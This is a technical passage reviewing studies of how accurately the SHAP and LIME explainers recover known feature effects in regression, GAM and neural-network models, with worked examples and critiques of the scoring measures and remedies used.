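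SHAP and LIME both did well on linear regression. Across the 20 datasets, SHAP averaged 0.920, with a low of 0.845, and LIME averaged 0.885, with a low of 0.747. On logistic regression the averages fell to 0.212 for SHAP and 0.258 for LIME, and on naive Bayes they were 0.228 and 0.137. Rahnama and colleagues conclude that these explanations can't currently be trusted for high-stakes classification. They suggest the scores may be low because both explainers fit linear models to predicted probabilities.

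That reason conflicts with their own description of the experiment, in which the explainers received log-odds. Measured in log-odds, a logistic regression is a linear model, so SHAP and LIME should do about as well on it as on a linear regression. The results by dataset suggest another cause. Six of the 20 classification datasets have no categorical features, and these are the averages when we separate them from the rest:

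| Model | Datasets | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | all 20 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Logistic regression | 6 without categorical features | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression | 14 with categorical features | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Naive Bayes | 6 without categorical features | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Naive Bayes | 14 with categorical features | −0.06 | 0.11 |

For logistic regression, nearly all of the failure occurs on datasets with categorical features. Rahnama and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the number of categorical features rose, and in their synthetic data this happened for linear regression too. So the type of model is probably not the main problem.

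### A target that depends on where zero is

Categorical features cause trouble partly because the target is the coefficient times the feature's value, which equals the exact SHAP value only if the feature's mean is zero.

In an example from Rahnama and colleagues, the SHAP values differ from the target. A logistic regression has two yes/no inputs, each with a coefficient of 0.422, and the person has a 1 on the first and a 0 on the second. The target is 0.422 for the first input and 0 for the second. If the background is the four possible combinations of inputs, each input has a mean of 0.5, and the exact SHAP values are 0.211 and −0.211. The second SHAP value is negative, even though its target is 0, because not having that feature lowers the person's score relative to the average.

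Rahnama and colleagues standardised the numerical features but turned each categorical feature into a set of 0/1 columns, one per category. Each person has a 1 in one column of the set and a 0 in the others, so the target values for most of these columns are tied at zero. Exact SHAP values would still rank the columns by coefficient and by how common each category is. With enough such columns, the comparison is largely between a real ranking and a set of ties. This can't be the only cause of SHAP's low scores, since it scored just 0.22 on the Spambase emails, which have 58 numerical features and no categorical ones. Kernel SHAP's default feature selection may have set many values to zero there.

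The same problem can arise with uncentred numerical features. Suppose the bank records income on a scale that is 2 units higher, so that the average is 2 and our applicant has 1.5. The intercept absorbs the shift, so the predictions and SHAP values stay the same. But the target for income changes from 3 × −0.5 = −1.5 to 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. Income is now the most important feature instead of the third, and the concordance of an exact SHAP explanation drops from 1 to 0.4.

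When Rahnama and colleagues rescaled each feature by its minimum and maximum, the accuracy of the logistic regressions hardly changed, but LIME's average score fell from 0.258 to 0.165 and SHAP's rose from 0.212 to 0.239. With naive Bayes, centring the features doesn't guarantee that the terms in the log-odds average zero, because those terms are nonlinear.

The study also tested local permutation importance, which replaces one feature with values from other people and records the average change in the output. For a linear model, this change equals the coefficient times (mean − value), which is the exact SHAP value with its sign reversed. The comparison ignored signs, so the two methods should have scored the same on linear regression. But permutation importance averaged 0.677, with scores above 0.99 on four datasets and −0.105 on another, while SHAP averaged 0.920. The difference must come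 from the rows that each method used for comparison or from implementation details.

Which version of LIME looks better also depends on the target. The study seems to have kept the default bins, since the 2021 version describes LIME's inputs as binary. For our loan applicant, default LIME has a concordance by size of 0.8 with coefficient × value, while the ideal LIME has only 0.2. The ideal LIME did better against the coefficients themselves. Wang and colleagues removed the bins to bring LIME closer to the marginal effects, but the bins help when the target is coefficient × value.

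### Models with curved terms

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) objected to earlier tests that scored SHAP values against raw coefficients, because SHAP values are contributions measured from a baseline. Before comparing, they added the average of each feature's true contribution back to its SHAP values. They also converted LIME's coefficients to the original units and multiplied them by the feature values, and they turned off LIME's binning and Kernel SHAP's feature selection.

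Their models are sums of terms that may curve and may involve more than one feature. Some were generalized additive models (GAMs), which fit a smooth curve to each term, and others were sums of small neural networks. If a term combines two features, no explainer that gives one number per feature can match it directly, so they compared the term with the sum of the two attributions. They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of contributions are proportional and 1 when they are at right angles. These are the average errors on tabular data:

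| Dataset | Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | GAM | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| | Neural networks | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | GAM | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| | Neural networks | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| HELOC | GAM | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| | Neural networks | 0.193 | 0.001 |

SHAP's explanations match the known model almost perfectly, as theory predicts. When a model is a sum of one-feature terms, a feature's exact interventional SHAP value is its term minus that term's average, so adding the average back gives the term itself. The experiment confirms that Kernel SHAP computes these values accurately in practice.

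But the correction makes the test easier. Suppose the true contributions are 10.5 and 20.2, and their averages are 10 and 20. If an explainer returned 0 for both features, the correction would change its values to 10 and 20, which have a cosine distance of about 0.0001 from the true contributions. The averages come from the model being explained, so a user with a real black box couldn't make the same correction.

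LIME estimates a local slope, which is a poor measure of a feature's contribution when the term is curved. If the score is the square of income and the applicant's income is 1, the true contribution is 1. The exact slope is 2, and multiplying it by the income still gives 2, twice the true contribution. This probably explains some of LIME's large errors on the GAMs, though a kernel that was too wide could have added to them.

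A version of SHAP designed for dependent features did worse than ordinary SHAP, with errors of 0.111 and 0.209 on the Boston data. This surprised Carmichael and Scheirer, but that version estimates observational values, and only interventional values match the model's own terms by construction.

They also generated 2,000 random formulas with up to 1,024 features. Every explainer's error grew as the formulas gained features and interactions, and SHAP had the lowest error throughout. LIME's results are hard to interpret because it produced explanations for only 39% of the formulas, compared with 91% for SHAP. Many formulas are undefined for some inputs, such as the logarithm of a negative number, and LIME's perturbed samples often included such inputs. Among formulas with many features, LIME explained only the simpler ones, so its error seemed to fall as features were added.

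### An audit that counted wrong signs

*A Framework for Auditing Multilevel Models using Explainability Methods* (Bhaumik, Dey and Kayal, 2022) reports how often an explainer gets the sign wrong, which the studies by Rahnama and colleagues and by Carmichael and Scheirer don't. Bhaumik and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 1,338 US health insurance records to predict whether a person's claim would exceed $6,000, using age, body mass index and number of children. The model is multilevel, meaning that some coefficients vary between groups, here four US regions. They ran Kernel SHAP on the log-odds and compared SHAP and LIME with the model's own coefficients, averaging over 50 random people and repeating the test ten times.

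SHAP gave the wrong sign for 2.6% to 9.2% of features, depending on the region, while LIME did so for about 60% in every region. But they ranked the features about equally well, with average rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.86 for SHAP and 0.72 to 0.92 for LIME. With only three features, swapping two adjacent features lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so an average of 0.80 could mean a perfect ranking for 60% of people and one such swap for the rest.

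LIME's 60% error rate is less alarming than it looks. Age, body mass index and number of children are never negative, so the target has the sign of the coefficient whether or not the coefficient is multiplied by the feature's value. If Bhaumik and colleagues kept LIME's default bins, an error rate of about 50% would be normal.

SHAP's error rate of 3% to 9% is stranger than LIME's, because exact SHAP values computed relative to an average person would also have the wrong sign about half the time. The low rate suggests that the audit either used a baseline near the bottom of each feature's range or centred the model's own contributions before comparing the signs. Centring would also have made default LIME's signs agree with the model's, so a low baseline seems more likely. Sampling error is an unlikely cause, because three features form only eight coalitions and Kernel SHAP can evaluate them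 all.

The audit framework assigns traffic-light colors to these rates, with green for up to 10% wrong signs and red for more than 20%. On this model, SHAP would be rated green and LIME red in all four regions. An auditor could turn SHAP's rating red too by switching its baseline to the average person.

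## SHAP and LIME on models learned from data: the 2024 experiments

In their 2024 simulations, Wang and colleagues ran SHAP and LIME on neural networks that had learned a known rule G from examples. Errors in these explanations can come from the network or the explainer.

### The loan simulation

The first test used 5,000 simulated loan applicants with ten features. The network predicted approval with an accuracy of 0.86 and an AUC of 0.93. The AUC is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen approved applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. Wang and colleagues explained the predictions for 100 applicants.

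Raw SHAP values did no better than random numbers on directionality and concordance. This is expected even for a perfect network, because SHAP values flip sign at the mean. LIME did better, as expected, because it estimates slopes when run without bins.

LIME's scores are therefore more informative about the network than SHAP's. When LIME gives the wrong sign for a feature with a real effect, the likely causes are errors in the network and LIME's sampling noise.

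But even LIME could hardly have reached a perfect average directionality, because the 2024 formula is so strict about features with almost no effect, which here are age and sex. If both always failed and every other sign was right, the average over the ten features would be 0.8.

### One hundred datasets

Wang and colleagues then generated 100 datasets, each with 3 to 100 features. The features were independent, and the true rule was linear with random whole-number coefficients from −10 to 10. SHAP's average directionality generally fell below 0.5 in datasets with more than 20 features, which could suggest that SHAP gets worse as features are added.

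Chance and the scoring formula would produce the same pattern. On average, one in 21 coefficients is zero, and a feature with a zero coefficient nearly always fails. For the other features, exact SHAP values have the right sign about half the time, so the expected score is 20/21 × 0.5 ≈ 0.48 whatever the number of features. But datasets with more features score below 0.5 more reliably. A dataset with three features usually has no zero coefficients, so whether it scores above or below 0.5 is a matter of chance. A dataset with 100 features almost always has several, and averaging over so many features leaves little random variation in the score.

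| Number of features | Chance that no coefficient is zero | Chance that exact SHAP values score below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 55% |
| 20 | 38% | 80% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% |

These figures assume symmetric features, 100 test rows per dataset and a network that has learned the rule perfectly. The SHAP result therefore needs no further explanation.

LIME's score, also near 0.5, does need an explanation. An ideal LIME run on a perfect network would get every sign right except those of the zero coefficients, and score about 0.95. The ridge penalty can't account for the gap. With 100 features, 1,000 samples and the default kernel width, it shrinks the coefficients by only about 0.25% and wouldn't change their signs.

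*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists two other weaknesses of LIME, its instability and the difficulty of fitting a linear model to many features. These don't seem large enough either. If half the variation in a 100-feature network's output were nonlinear, LIME's regression would treat that half as noise. With 1,000 samples, LIME would still get the wrong sign for only about 6% of the features with non-zero coefficients.

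LIME's default of reporting only ten features might contribute. In a 20-feature dataset, the other ten features would get no coefficient, which would limit directionality to about 0.5. With 100 features the limit would be about 0.1, so the default couldn't keep the score near 0.5 across the whole range.

The networks may have learned the rule badly. *Explainability in machine learning* (Cickovic and Serafino, 2026), by two members of the Bank of England's staff, makes this more plausible. It reports a test on 50,000 rows of generated data with 50 features and a linear rule plus noise. Linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network were fitted to the data, and SHAP, LIME and two other methods ranked the features. Over 500 repetitions with independent features, every method's rankings agreed almost perfectly with the true one. The measure covers only the order of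 the top ten features, not the signs. Still, it is hard to see how a network could produce the right ranking without having learned most of the rule, and 50 features were evidently not too many for LIME when there were 1,000 rows per feature.

### What normalizing recovered

In the loan simulation, normalizing the SHAP values (dividing each by the applicant's distance from the mean) raised their average concordance from near 0 to about 0.6. This is the paper's best evidence that the network had learned something about G that the raw SHAP values did not show, because dividing random errors by a known distance would not have produced a meaningful ranking.

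Normalized values would score 1 if the network had learned a linear rule perfectly. The shortfall of 0.4 must come from the network, from correlated features, or from the division, which magnifies small errors near the mean. The errors may be limited to the less important features. As calculated earlier, an explainer that orders the top three of ten features correctly and shuffles the rest would average 0.66. A concordance of 0.6 could therefore come from an explanation that is useful for choosing a few factors to study, or from one with errors throughout.

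### How accurate the network has to be

Wang and colleagues compared networks with AUCs of about 0.60, 0.93 and 0.99, and concluded that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient.

We can estimate how much of G each of these networks could have learned. Assume that approval depends only on whether an applicant's true score is above average, and that the true scores and the network's scores both follow normal curves. If r is the correlation between them, then:

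AUC = 1/2 + (2/π) × arcsin(r / √2)

Solving for r gives the second column below. The third column is the share of features for which the network itself has the right sign, assuming that the network is linear, its errors point in random directions, and there are ten independent features of equal strength.

| AUC | Correlation with the true score | Signs the network has right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.22 | 58% |
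| 0.93 | 0.88 | 97% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 100% |

If approval is partly random, even a perfect network has an AUC below 1, and the correlations are higher than these. But if the outcomes involve little randomness, a network with an AUC of 0.60 has learned so little about G that even a flawless explanation of it would do only slightly better than chance. A low score in that case is not evidence against SHAP or LIME.

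An AUC of 0.93 is enough to expect the network to have the right sign for strong features, but not for weak ones. If one of the ten features had a fifth of the others' effect, the network would have that feature's sign right only about 63% of the time. A wrong sign would barely reduce accuracy, because the feature hardly affects the predictions.

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, reach a similar conclusion in theory. They study measures of a feature's overall importance, such as how much worse the predictions become without it. They show that, for expressive models, the error in these estimates depends mainly on the model's excess risk, which is how much worse it predicts than the best possible model. Their results don't cover LIME or individual SHAP values, but the dependence on M is the same.

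### Features that depend on one another

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether explanations are correct when features depend on each other. Wang and colleagues compared the original loan data, in which marital status influences whether an applicant has a cosigner, with a version in which all the features are independent. When "Married" determined "Cosigner", the explanations almost never gave "Married" the right sign.

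Random errors would have given the right sign half the time, so the errors must have been systematic. They could come from the network. In the earlier invented example, marriage adds 1 point and a cosigner adds 1.5. Suppose that every married applicant has a cosigner and nobody else does. The two features are then identical in the data, so the network can give them 1 and 1.5, 2.5 and 0, or −0.5 and 3, and its predictions will be the same. In the last case, a perfect explainer reports a negative effect of marriage for all 100 applicants, because they all share one network.

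The wrong signs could also come from the target, if Wang and colleagues scored the explanation for "Married" against its total effect, which includes the benefit of having a cosigner. When the direct effect is negative and the total effect is positive, the explanation has the wrong sign for everyone, even if the network has learned G exactly.

Credit score, which has a coefficient of 5 in the rule, causes a less visible problem because Wang and colleagues calculated it from four other features without adding noise. Suppose credit score were A + B. A rule with coefficients of 5 for credit score and 0 for A and B would make the same predictions as one with 0 for credit score and 5 for each of A and B. If the real formula is also linear, the network could not learn from any amount of data how to divide the effect between credit score and those four features, so part of its low concordance was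 unavoidable.

Cickovic and Serafino also repeated their experiment with correlated features. Most of the correlations were weak, with a median absolute value of about 0.20, but the median rank agreement typically fell from almost 1 to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative agreement. Features among the true top three often dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

Correlation can't easily explain such a drop for linear regression. With 50,000 rows, even if the other features predict a feature with an R² of 0.9, its coefficient has a standard error of only about 1.4% of the noise's standard deviation, so the fitted coefficients should be close to the true ones. If the explanations of those regressions put the features in the wrong order, the cause was more likely the explainers' ranking method or unequal spreads among the features. Flexible models such as forests can more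 easily replace one correlated feature with another.

### Testing whether a remedy works

Wang and colleagues tried several remedies to improve the explanations and tested whether the gains were statistically significant. The scores with and without each remedy come from the same 100 applicants, so such a test compares the average gain with its variation across applicants. If a remedy raises concordance by 0.05 on average, and the gain has a standard deviation of 0.2 across applicants, the standard error is 0.2 / √100 = 0.02. The gain is then 2.5 times the standard error, which is more than chance in the choice of applicants would usually produce.

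But a researcher with new data has a new network as well as new applicants. If half the variation in the gain came from differences between trained networks, 100 applicants who share a network would provide as much evidence as this many independent cases:

100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 2

A significant result therefore shows that the remedy would probably also help other applicants whose predictions come from this network, but not that it would help with a retrained network. To show that, Wang and colleagues would have had to retrain the networks and repeat the comparison many times, as Cickovic and Serafino did with their 500 runs.

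### Averaging LIME runs and networks

Wang and colleagues had some success with averaging LIME's coefficients over repeated runs. LIME draws random samples, so two runs on the same applicant give slightly different coefficients. Averaging 100 runs cuts this noise to a tenth. This is much the same as running LIME once with 100 times as many samples, except that the ridge penalty applies separately to each small run. Averaging helps most with features such as age and sex, where a little noise can make the explanation fail the test. It can't correct anything the network has learned wrongly, because all 100 runs explain the same network.

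Averaging ten networks reduces a different error. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points disagree about some features, and averaging cancels part of that disagreement but leaves the errors they share. If half of the error variance comes from the random start and half from the training data, averaging ten networks reduces the total by only 45%. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) also found that a set of models can bring attributions closer to the ground truth than a single model does.

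How many networks are enough depends on how close the features are in importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved, with a computer-checked proof, that no ranking of correlated features can reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties all at once. In their credit example, income and the ratio of debt to income are strongly correlated, and SHAP ranks either one first about half the time across 20 retrainings. They found instability of this kind in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their formula for the number of models is:

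models needed = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

Here Δ is the difference between two features' average importances, and σ is how much that difference varies from one training run to another. By this formula, ten networks are enough when Δ is at least about half of σ. Caraker and colleagues recommend 25 or more networks for general use.

A stable ranking can still be wrong about G. If training always favours the earlier model with equal coefficients for income and credit history, averaging a thousand networks makes the ranking more stable but doesn't correct the error.

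It can also matter whether one averages the models or their explanations. Paillard and colleagues show that explaining one averaged model gives more accurate importances than averaging the importances of the separate models. For SHAP values, both methods give the same result if the background data are the same, because a SHAP value is a weighted sum of model outputs. The same is true of LIME coefficients computed from the same samples. The results can differ when we take absolute values before averaging. Suppose one network gives age a coefficient of 0.3 and another gives it −0.3, while the true effect is zero. The averaged network has the correct coefficient of 0, but the average of the absolute values is 0.3.

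### A network with two nodes

Another remedy was to shrink the network to two hidden nodes. With ten inputs and a single hidden layer, it then has only 25 adjustable numbers, so it is less flexible and less able to fit noise. Its output is close to a weighted sum of the inputs passed through a smooth curve, which suits a linear rule like the one in the simulated loans.

That makes the remedy hard to recommend more widely. A logistic regression would have been simpler, with 11 adjustable numbers and coefficients that need no explainer. People generally choose neural networks because they suspect that the real relationship is not linear. A two-node network may miss the curves and interactions they hoped to find, and if the relationship turns out to be linear, they could have used the regression instead.

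### Mixing SHAP with LIME, and voting

Two other remedies failed. One was to combine SHAP and LIME explanations in the hope that each would correct the other's errors. Averaging two exact explanations can produce a wrong one. For the loan applicant from the earlier sections, debt has the second-largest effect on the score, but its SHAP value of 2 and its ideal LIME coefficient of −2 average to zero, the same as for age.

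*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) warns that averaging several explanation methods can cause this kind of cancellation. If two methods give a feature the value v and a third gives it −2v, the average is zero even though the feature is relevant according to all three.

Normalizing the SHAP values before combining them with LIME coefficients removes the conflict of signs but leaves little reason to combine them. For a linear model, normalized SHAP values equal ideal LIME coefficients, so averaging them adds no information. If the network has learned a coefficient wrongly, both methods give the wrong coefficient.

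The second failure was Borda voting, which combines rankings by awarding points. With four features, each ranking gives 3 points to its first feature, 2 to its second, 1 to its third and none to its last. For our applicant, SHAP ranks the features by size as credit history, debt, income, age, while LIME ranks them as income, debt, credit history, age. Income, debt and credit history tie at 4 points, so the vote determines only that age comes last. Ranking by size also discards the signs, so the vote can't improve directionality.

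Voting and averaging work when errors are independent. Repeated LIME runs have independent sampling errors, and separately trained networks have partly independent training errors. SHAP and LIME explanations of the same network share its errors and differ mainly because they measure different things.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a newer study of credit risk, found the same problem. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but the order of those eight agreed only weakly (a Kendall correlation of 0.43, not significantly different from zero). The feature LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. The study concludes that averaging two such rankings gives one that is "not the consensus of anything", but its evidence does support using the shared features as a shortlist.

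### The Boston mortgage case

Finally, Wang and colleagues applied their remedies to real records of mortgage applications in Boston. Nobody knows the true rule behind real lending decisions, so they used the coefficients of a published logistic regression instead. The remedies brought the explanations closer to those coefficients, but they still concluded that it is often inappropriate to draw conclusions about data from SHAP and LIME.

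The regression is a respectable benchmark, since economists would normally use such a model to study lending, but it is another trained model, not G. The comparison measures whether a network and a regression agree about Boston mortgage lending, and they can agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose lenders also consider savings, which the records omit. If the true score is 3 × income + 2 × savings, and their correlation is 0.5, a linear model without savings gives income a coefficient of 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. A network without savings data will tend to overstate the effect of income too, and this shared error will count as success in the comparison.

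The coefficients are also estimates. If one is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.1, the data are quite compatible with a negative effect, yet directionality would count the positive sign as correct. If lenders penalize high debt more when the applicant's income is low, a regression without that interaction misstates the effects of both features, and a network that had learned the interaction would score lower because of it.

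A more basic doubt concerns one of the regression's features, the type of institution that bought the loan from the original lender, recorded as a code from 0 to 9. In the federal reporting scheme, 0 means that the lender kept the loan or never made it, and the other digits stand for kinds of buyer. The digits are labels, not quantities, so treating the code as a single number gives its coefficient no clear meaning.

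The code also comes after the decision it is supposed to explain. A lender can't sell a loan it refused to make, so any code other than 0 shows that the bank approved the application. In error-free records, an ordinary logistic regression would have no finite coefficient for such a code, because a more extreme coefficient would always improve the predictions for sold loans without changing those for applications coded 0. A finite estimate has to come from recording errors or a limit in the fitting procedure. A network trained with the code would probably rely on it, and an explainer that ranked it highly would be faithful to the network and agree with the regression. But the buyer of a loan can't be the reason a bank approved it if the sale was settled only afterwards.

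## The revised measures of direction and strength

In their revised paper, Wang and colleagues dropped directionality, concordance and relevance. They instead scored SHAP and LIME on two new measures, neither of which directly replaces relevance. Direction alignment tests whether a feature's attribution moves in the same direction as the true outcome when the feature changes. Strength alignment compares the explainer's overall ranking of the features in M with its ranking of the same features in G.

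The revised text is undated, but its literature search runs to January 2026. It seems not to have appeared in a journal by May 2026, when Wang's own list, *Publications*, included only a 2024 preprint by the same four authors.

### Direction alignment

To compute the score for SHAP, take one person, change one feature by a fixed step, leave the other features alone and run the explainer again. Then compare two differences:

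direction alignment = share of tests in which (attribution after − attribution before) has the same sign as (true outcome after − true outcome before)

If the true outcome doesn't change, the attribution passes as long as its own change stays below a small threshold. For our loan applicant, with the explainer running directly on the true formula, a step of one standard deviation gives:

| Feature | Applicant's value, before and after | SHAP value, before and after | Change in SHAP value | Change in true score |
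|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.5, 0.5 | −1.5, 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Debt | −1, 0 | 2, 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Credit history | 2.5, 3.5 | 2.5, 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Age | 1.5, 2.5 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every feature passes, including income and debt, which failed on directionality. A SHAP value in a linear model is the coefficient times the distance from the mean. Subtracting one SHAP value from another cancels the mean and leaves the coefficient times the step, which is also the change in the outcome. Exact SHAP values of a linear model therefore score 1 instead of about one half, with the same explainer and model.

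The same cancellation occurs in any model that is a sum of curves, one per feature. When the score is the square of income, an applicant with an income of 0.5 has a SHAP value of −0.75, and dividing that value by the income's distance from the mean gave the wrong sign. Raising the income to 1.5 raises the SHAP value to 1.25, and this change of 2 equals the change in the score.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns what a user can infer from one attribution. Their result relies on pairs of models like the earlier A and B, which both give income an attribution of 1.5 when income is 0.5. When income is 1.5, the attribution is 4.5 under A and −1.5 under B, so a user can tell the two models apart from a second explanation.

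But two runs of M would give the direction of the effect in M without an explainer, so the score rather overstates SHAP's usefulness.

Direction alignment also tests a more careful reading of SHAP than many researchers use. In that reading, the analyst uses a dependence plot, which plots each person's SHAP value for a feature against their value of that feature. If the points slope upwards, the analyst concludes that the feature raises the outcome. A high score supports that conclusion, but not the claim that one positive SHAP value indicates a positive effect.

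### When a correct SHAP explanation fails

Suppose the true rule is f = x1 × x2, where the two features are independent and have means of 0 and 2. We run SHAP on the rule itself, so there is no trained model to blame. The exact SHAP value of x1 is the average of what it adds in the two possible orders:

- If x1 joins first, x2 is still unknown and counts as its mean of 2. The expected output rises from 0 to 2 × x1.
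- If x1 joins second, the output rises from 0 to x1 × x2.

SHAP value of x1 = x1 × (2 + x2) / 2

At the point (1, −1), the SHAP value is 0.5. If x1 increases by 1, the SHAP value doubles to 1, while the outcome falls from −1 to −2. Because the two move in opposite directions, a correct explanation of the true rule fails.

With two features, the change in a SHAP value is always halfway between the step's effect for this person and its average effect over the background data. Here the outcome falls by 1 for this person but rises by 2 on average, so the SHAP value changes by +0.5. That change is correct by SHAP's definition, but direction alignment compares it only with the effect for this person.

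SHAP moves the wrong way whenever x2 lies between −2 and 0, so how often this happens depends on the spread of x2. If x2 follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, this affects about 2% of people. With a standard deviation of 2, it affects nearly 14%.

If both features had a mean of 0, the SHAP value of x1 would be x1 × x2 / 2, and its direction would always be right. Wang and colleagues gave the features in their simulations a mean of 0, so those simulations could not have revealed the problem with a pure product. Centring the features doesn't help when a feature also has an effect of its own. For the rule x1 + x1 × x2, with standard normal features, the true slope for x1 is 1 + x2 and the slope of its SHAP value is 1 + x2/2. These slopes have opposite signs when x2 is between −2 and −1, which is again the case for nearly 14% of people.

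LIME can fail on the same product. Without bins, and with normally distributed samples, its coefficient for x1 is the weighted average of x2 among the samples. With its default settings, LIME samples around the average person. If x2 has a standard deviation of 1, the coefficient at (1, −1) is then about +0.59, although the true slope is −1. Centring the samples on the person being explained gives −1.

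### LIME takes a different test

Wang and colleagues used steps of 1 to 3 standard deviations for SHAP but 0.1 for LIME. A LIME coefficient is already a rate of change, so two coefficients don't need to be compared. Multiplying the coefficient by a small step gives the change it implies, so the test only checks whether the coefficient has the right sign, which for a linear rule is the same as the old directionality measure.

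A long step would be unfair to LIME when the rule is curved. If the score is the square of income and the applicant's income is −1, a step of 0.1 lowers the score from 1 to 0.81, while a step of 3 raises it from 1 to 4. LIME's slope of −2 fits the small step but can't also fit the large one. SHAP values are recomputed after the step, so they fit both.

A short step would test SHAP unfairly when M is built from decision trees, because its predictions change only where a tree splits the data. If the splits on income are half a standard deviation apart, a step of 0.1 standard deviations crosses one only a fifth of the time, and otherwise the SHAP value doesn't change. Longer steps avoid this, but a step of 3 standard deviations takes an average person beyond about 99.9% of the population, where M had almost no training data.

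Each step length suits its method, but because the lengths differ, the direction scores for SHAP and LIME measure different things. A difference between the scores could come from the step length as well as the explainer.

### Strength alignment

For the ranking score, the researcher runs the same explainer on M and on G, averages the sizes of the attributions over many people to get each feature's overall importance, and computes the rank correlation between the two lists:

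strength alignment = rank correlation of (importances the explainer gives for M, importances the same explainer gives for G)

This removes several faults of concordance. The sign flip at the mean no longer matters because the importances ignore signs. SHAP also ranks features by contribution rather than slope, which put the rare bankruptcies of the earlier example below a feature with a smaller coefficient. This no longer counts against SHAP because the same order now appears on both sides of the comparison.

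The same design prevents the score from detecting errors that the explainer makes on both models. If an explainer ranks features by their column order in the spreadsheet, whatever the model, its rankings for M and G are identical and it scores 1. An explainer that reversed the correct order for both models would also score 1. Strength alignment therefore measures how similar M and G appear under a given explainer, whether or not its rankings are correct.

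Random error has the opposite effect. If two runs of an explainer on one model agree with a correlation of only 0.9, even a perfect M will score about 0.9. An unstable method therefore scores lower than a stable one, even if the stable one is no more accurate. Running the explainer twice on G with different random seeds would show how high the score could go.

Direction alignment detects some errors that strength alignment misses. An M with all of G's signs reversed has a strength alignment of 1 but a direction alignment of 0, and the spreadsheet explainer fails the direction test because its numbers never change. But an explainer can pass both tests and still be wrong. Suppose it multiplies the applicant's distance from the mean by the sign of the model's slope and by the column number. With income, debt and credit history in columns 1, 2 and 3, it gets every direction right and reports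 the same ranking for M and G, but that ranking puts credit history first and income third, the reverse of their true order.

SHAP's importances do follow the model. We know this from its formula and from tests on readable models, but strength alignment can't show it.

### Eighty-one simulated datasets

Wang and colleagues applied the new measures to 81 simulated datasets, which they made by varying four factors at three levels each. For each dataset, they explained the best model they had trained and averaged the direction scores over the top five features.

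Alignment was high on average, and SHAP did better than LIME, but in the worst cases the scores fell to about 0.5. For direction, that is no better than random guessing. For strength it is less alarming, because random rankings average 0. A rank correlation of 0.5 over a long list means the explainer orders roughly two out of three pairs of features correctly, which is still a poor basis for advice on which factors matter most.

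A researcher with one real dataset has only one draw from such a distribution and doesn't know G, so the average is only somewhat reassuring. It would help to know in advance which datasets will turn out badly, and much of the revised paper is about that.

The model's accuracy is one guide to SHAP's direction alignment, which rose by 0.104 for each 0.05 increase in accuracy. That rate can't hold for long, since an alignment score of 0.5 would reach the maximum of 1 once accuracy had risen by 0.24. Over the range where it holds, though, the effect is large, because raising accuracy by 5 points corrects about one direction in ten.

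Turning this into a minimum accuracy for real data is harder, because nobody knows how much of the outcome is noise. If chance reversed a fifth of all yes/no outcomes, an M with an accuracy of 0.8 might have learned G completely.

Wang and colleagues also examined the influence of correlation between features, but their design limits the effect it could have. Only one pair of features was ever correlated, and at the highest setting, one was an exact copy of the other.

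With an exact copy, as with marriage and the cosigner earlier, M can learn only the sum of the two effects. If the true coefficients are 3 and −1, a model that splits the total evenly gives each feature a coefficient of 1, so an exact explanation has the wrong direction for the second feature in every instance. If they are 2 and 1, an even split gives 1.5 for each and both directions are right, so whether the directions are right depends on the signs the researcher chose.

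Weaker correlations mostly make the estimates less certain. In a linear regression, a correlation of 0.5 between two features raises the variance of their coefficients by a third, and a correlation of 0.9 raises it more than fivefold. A single pair can directly affect at most two of the five features in the average, so even if both are always wrong, the direction score is still 0.6 when the other three are right. But business data usually contain many correlated features, and in Cickovic and Serafino's experiment even mostly weak correlations were associated with much worse rankings. The average alignment in the 81 datasets is therefore probably better than it would be in a typical business dataset.

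### Contradictory results on averaging

The revised paper's main text and online appendix give conflicting results for both kinds of averaging in the robustness checks. According to the main text, averaging explanations over several models improves SHAP's direction alignment, but according to the appendix, it significantly lowers that alignment. The results for averaging LIME over random seeds also conflict.

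Averaging could help or hurt. Compared with using the single best model, averaging over several also brings in slightly worse ones. For LIME, the effect depends on whether M has the sign right. Suppose LIME's coefficient for a feature averages 0.1 and varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2. One run then has a positive sign 69% of the time, and an average of ten runs does 94% of the time. This is an improvement if the true effect is positive, but if it is negative, M has the sign wrong and averaging reduces the share of correct signs from 31% to 6%.

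So nobody should adopt or reject either kind of averaging based on this paper until Wang and colleagues say which account is right.

### Why the verdict became milder

In the 2024 version, LIME did better than raw SHAP in the loan simulation, and the paper advised against using either to draw conclusions about data. In the revision, which changed almost everything in the experiment, both methods usually align with the data and SHAP does better than LIME.

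| | 2024 experiments | Revised experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test for SHAP | Sign of the attribution | Sign of the change in the attribution |
| Sign test for LIME | Sign of the coefficient | Sign of the coefficient |
| Features in the average sign score | All | Five top features |
| Ranking test | One person's attributions against marginal effects | Overall importances for M against those for G |
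| Models | Neural networks | Best model for each dataset |
| Data | Simulated loans; 100 linear datasets with independent features | 81 datasets with at most one correlated pair |

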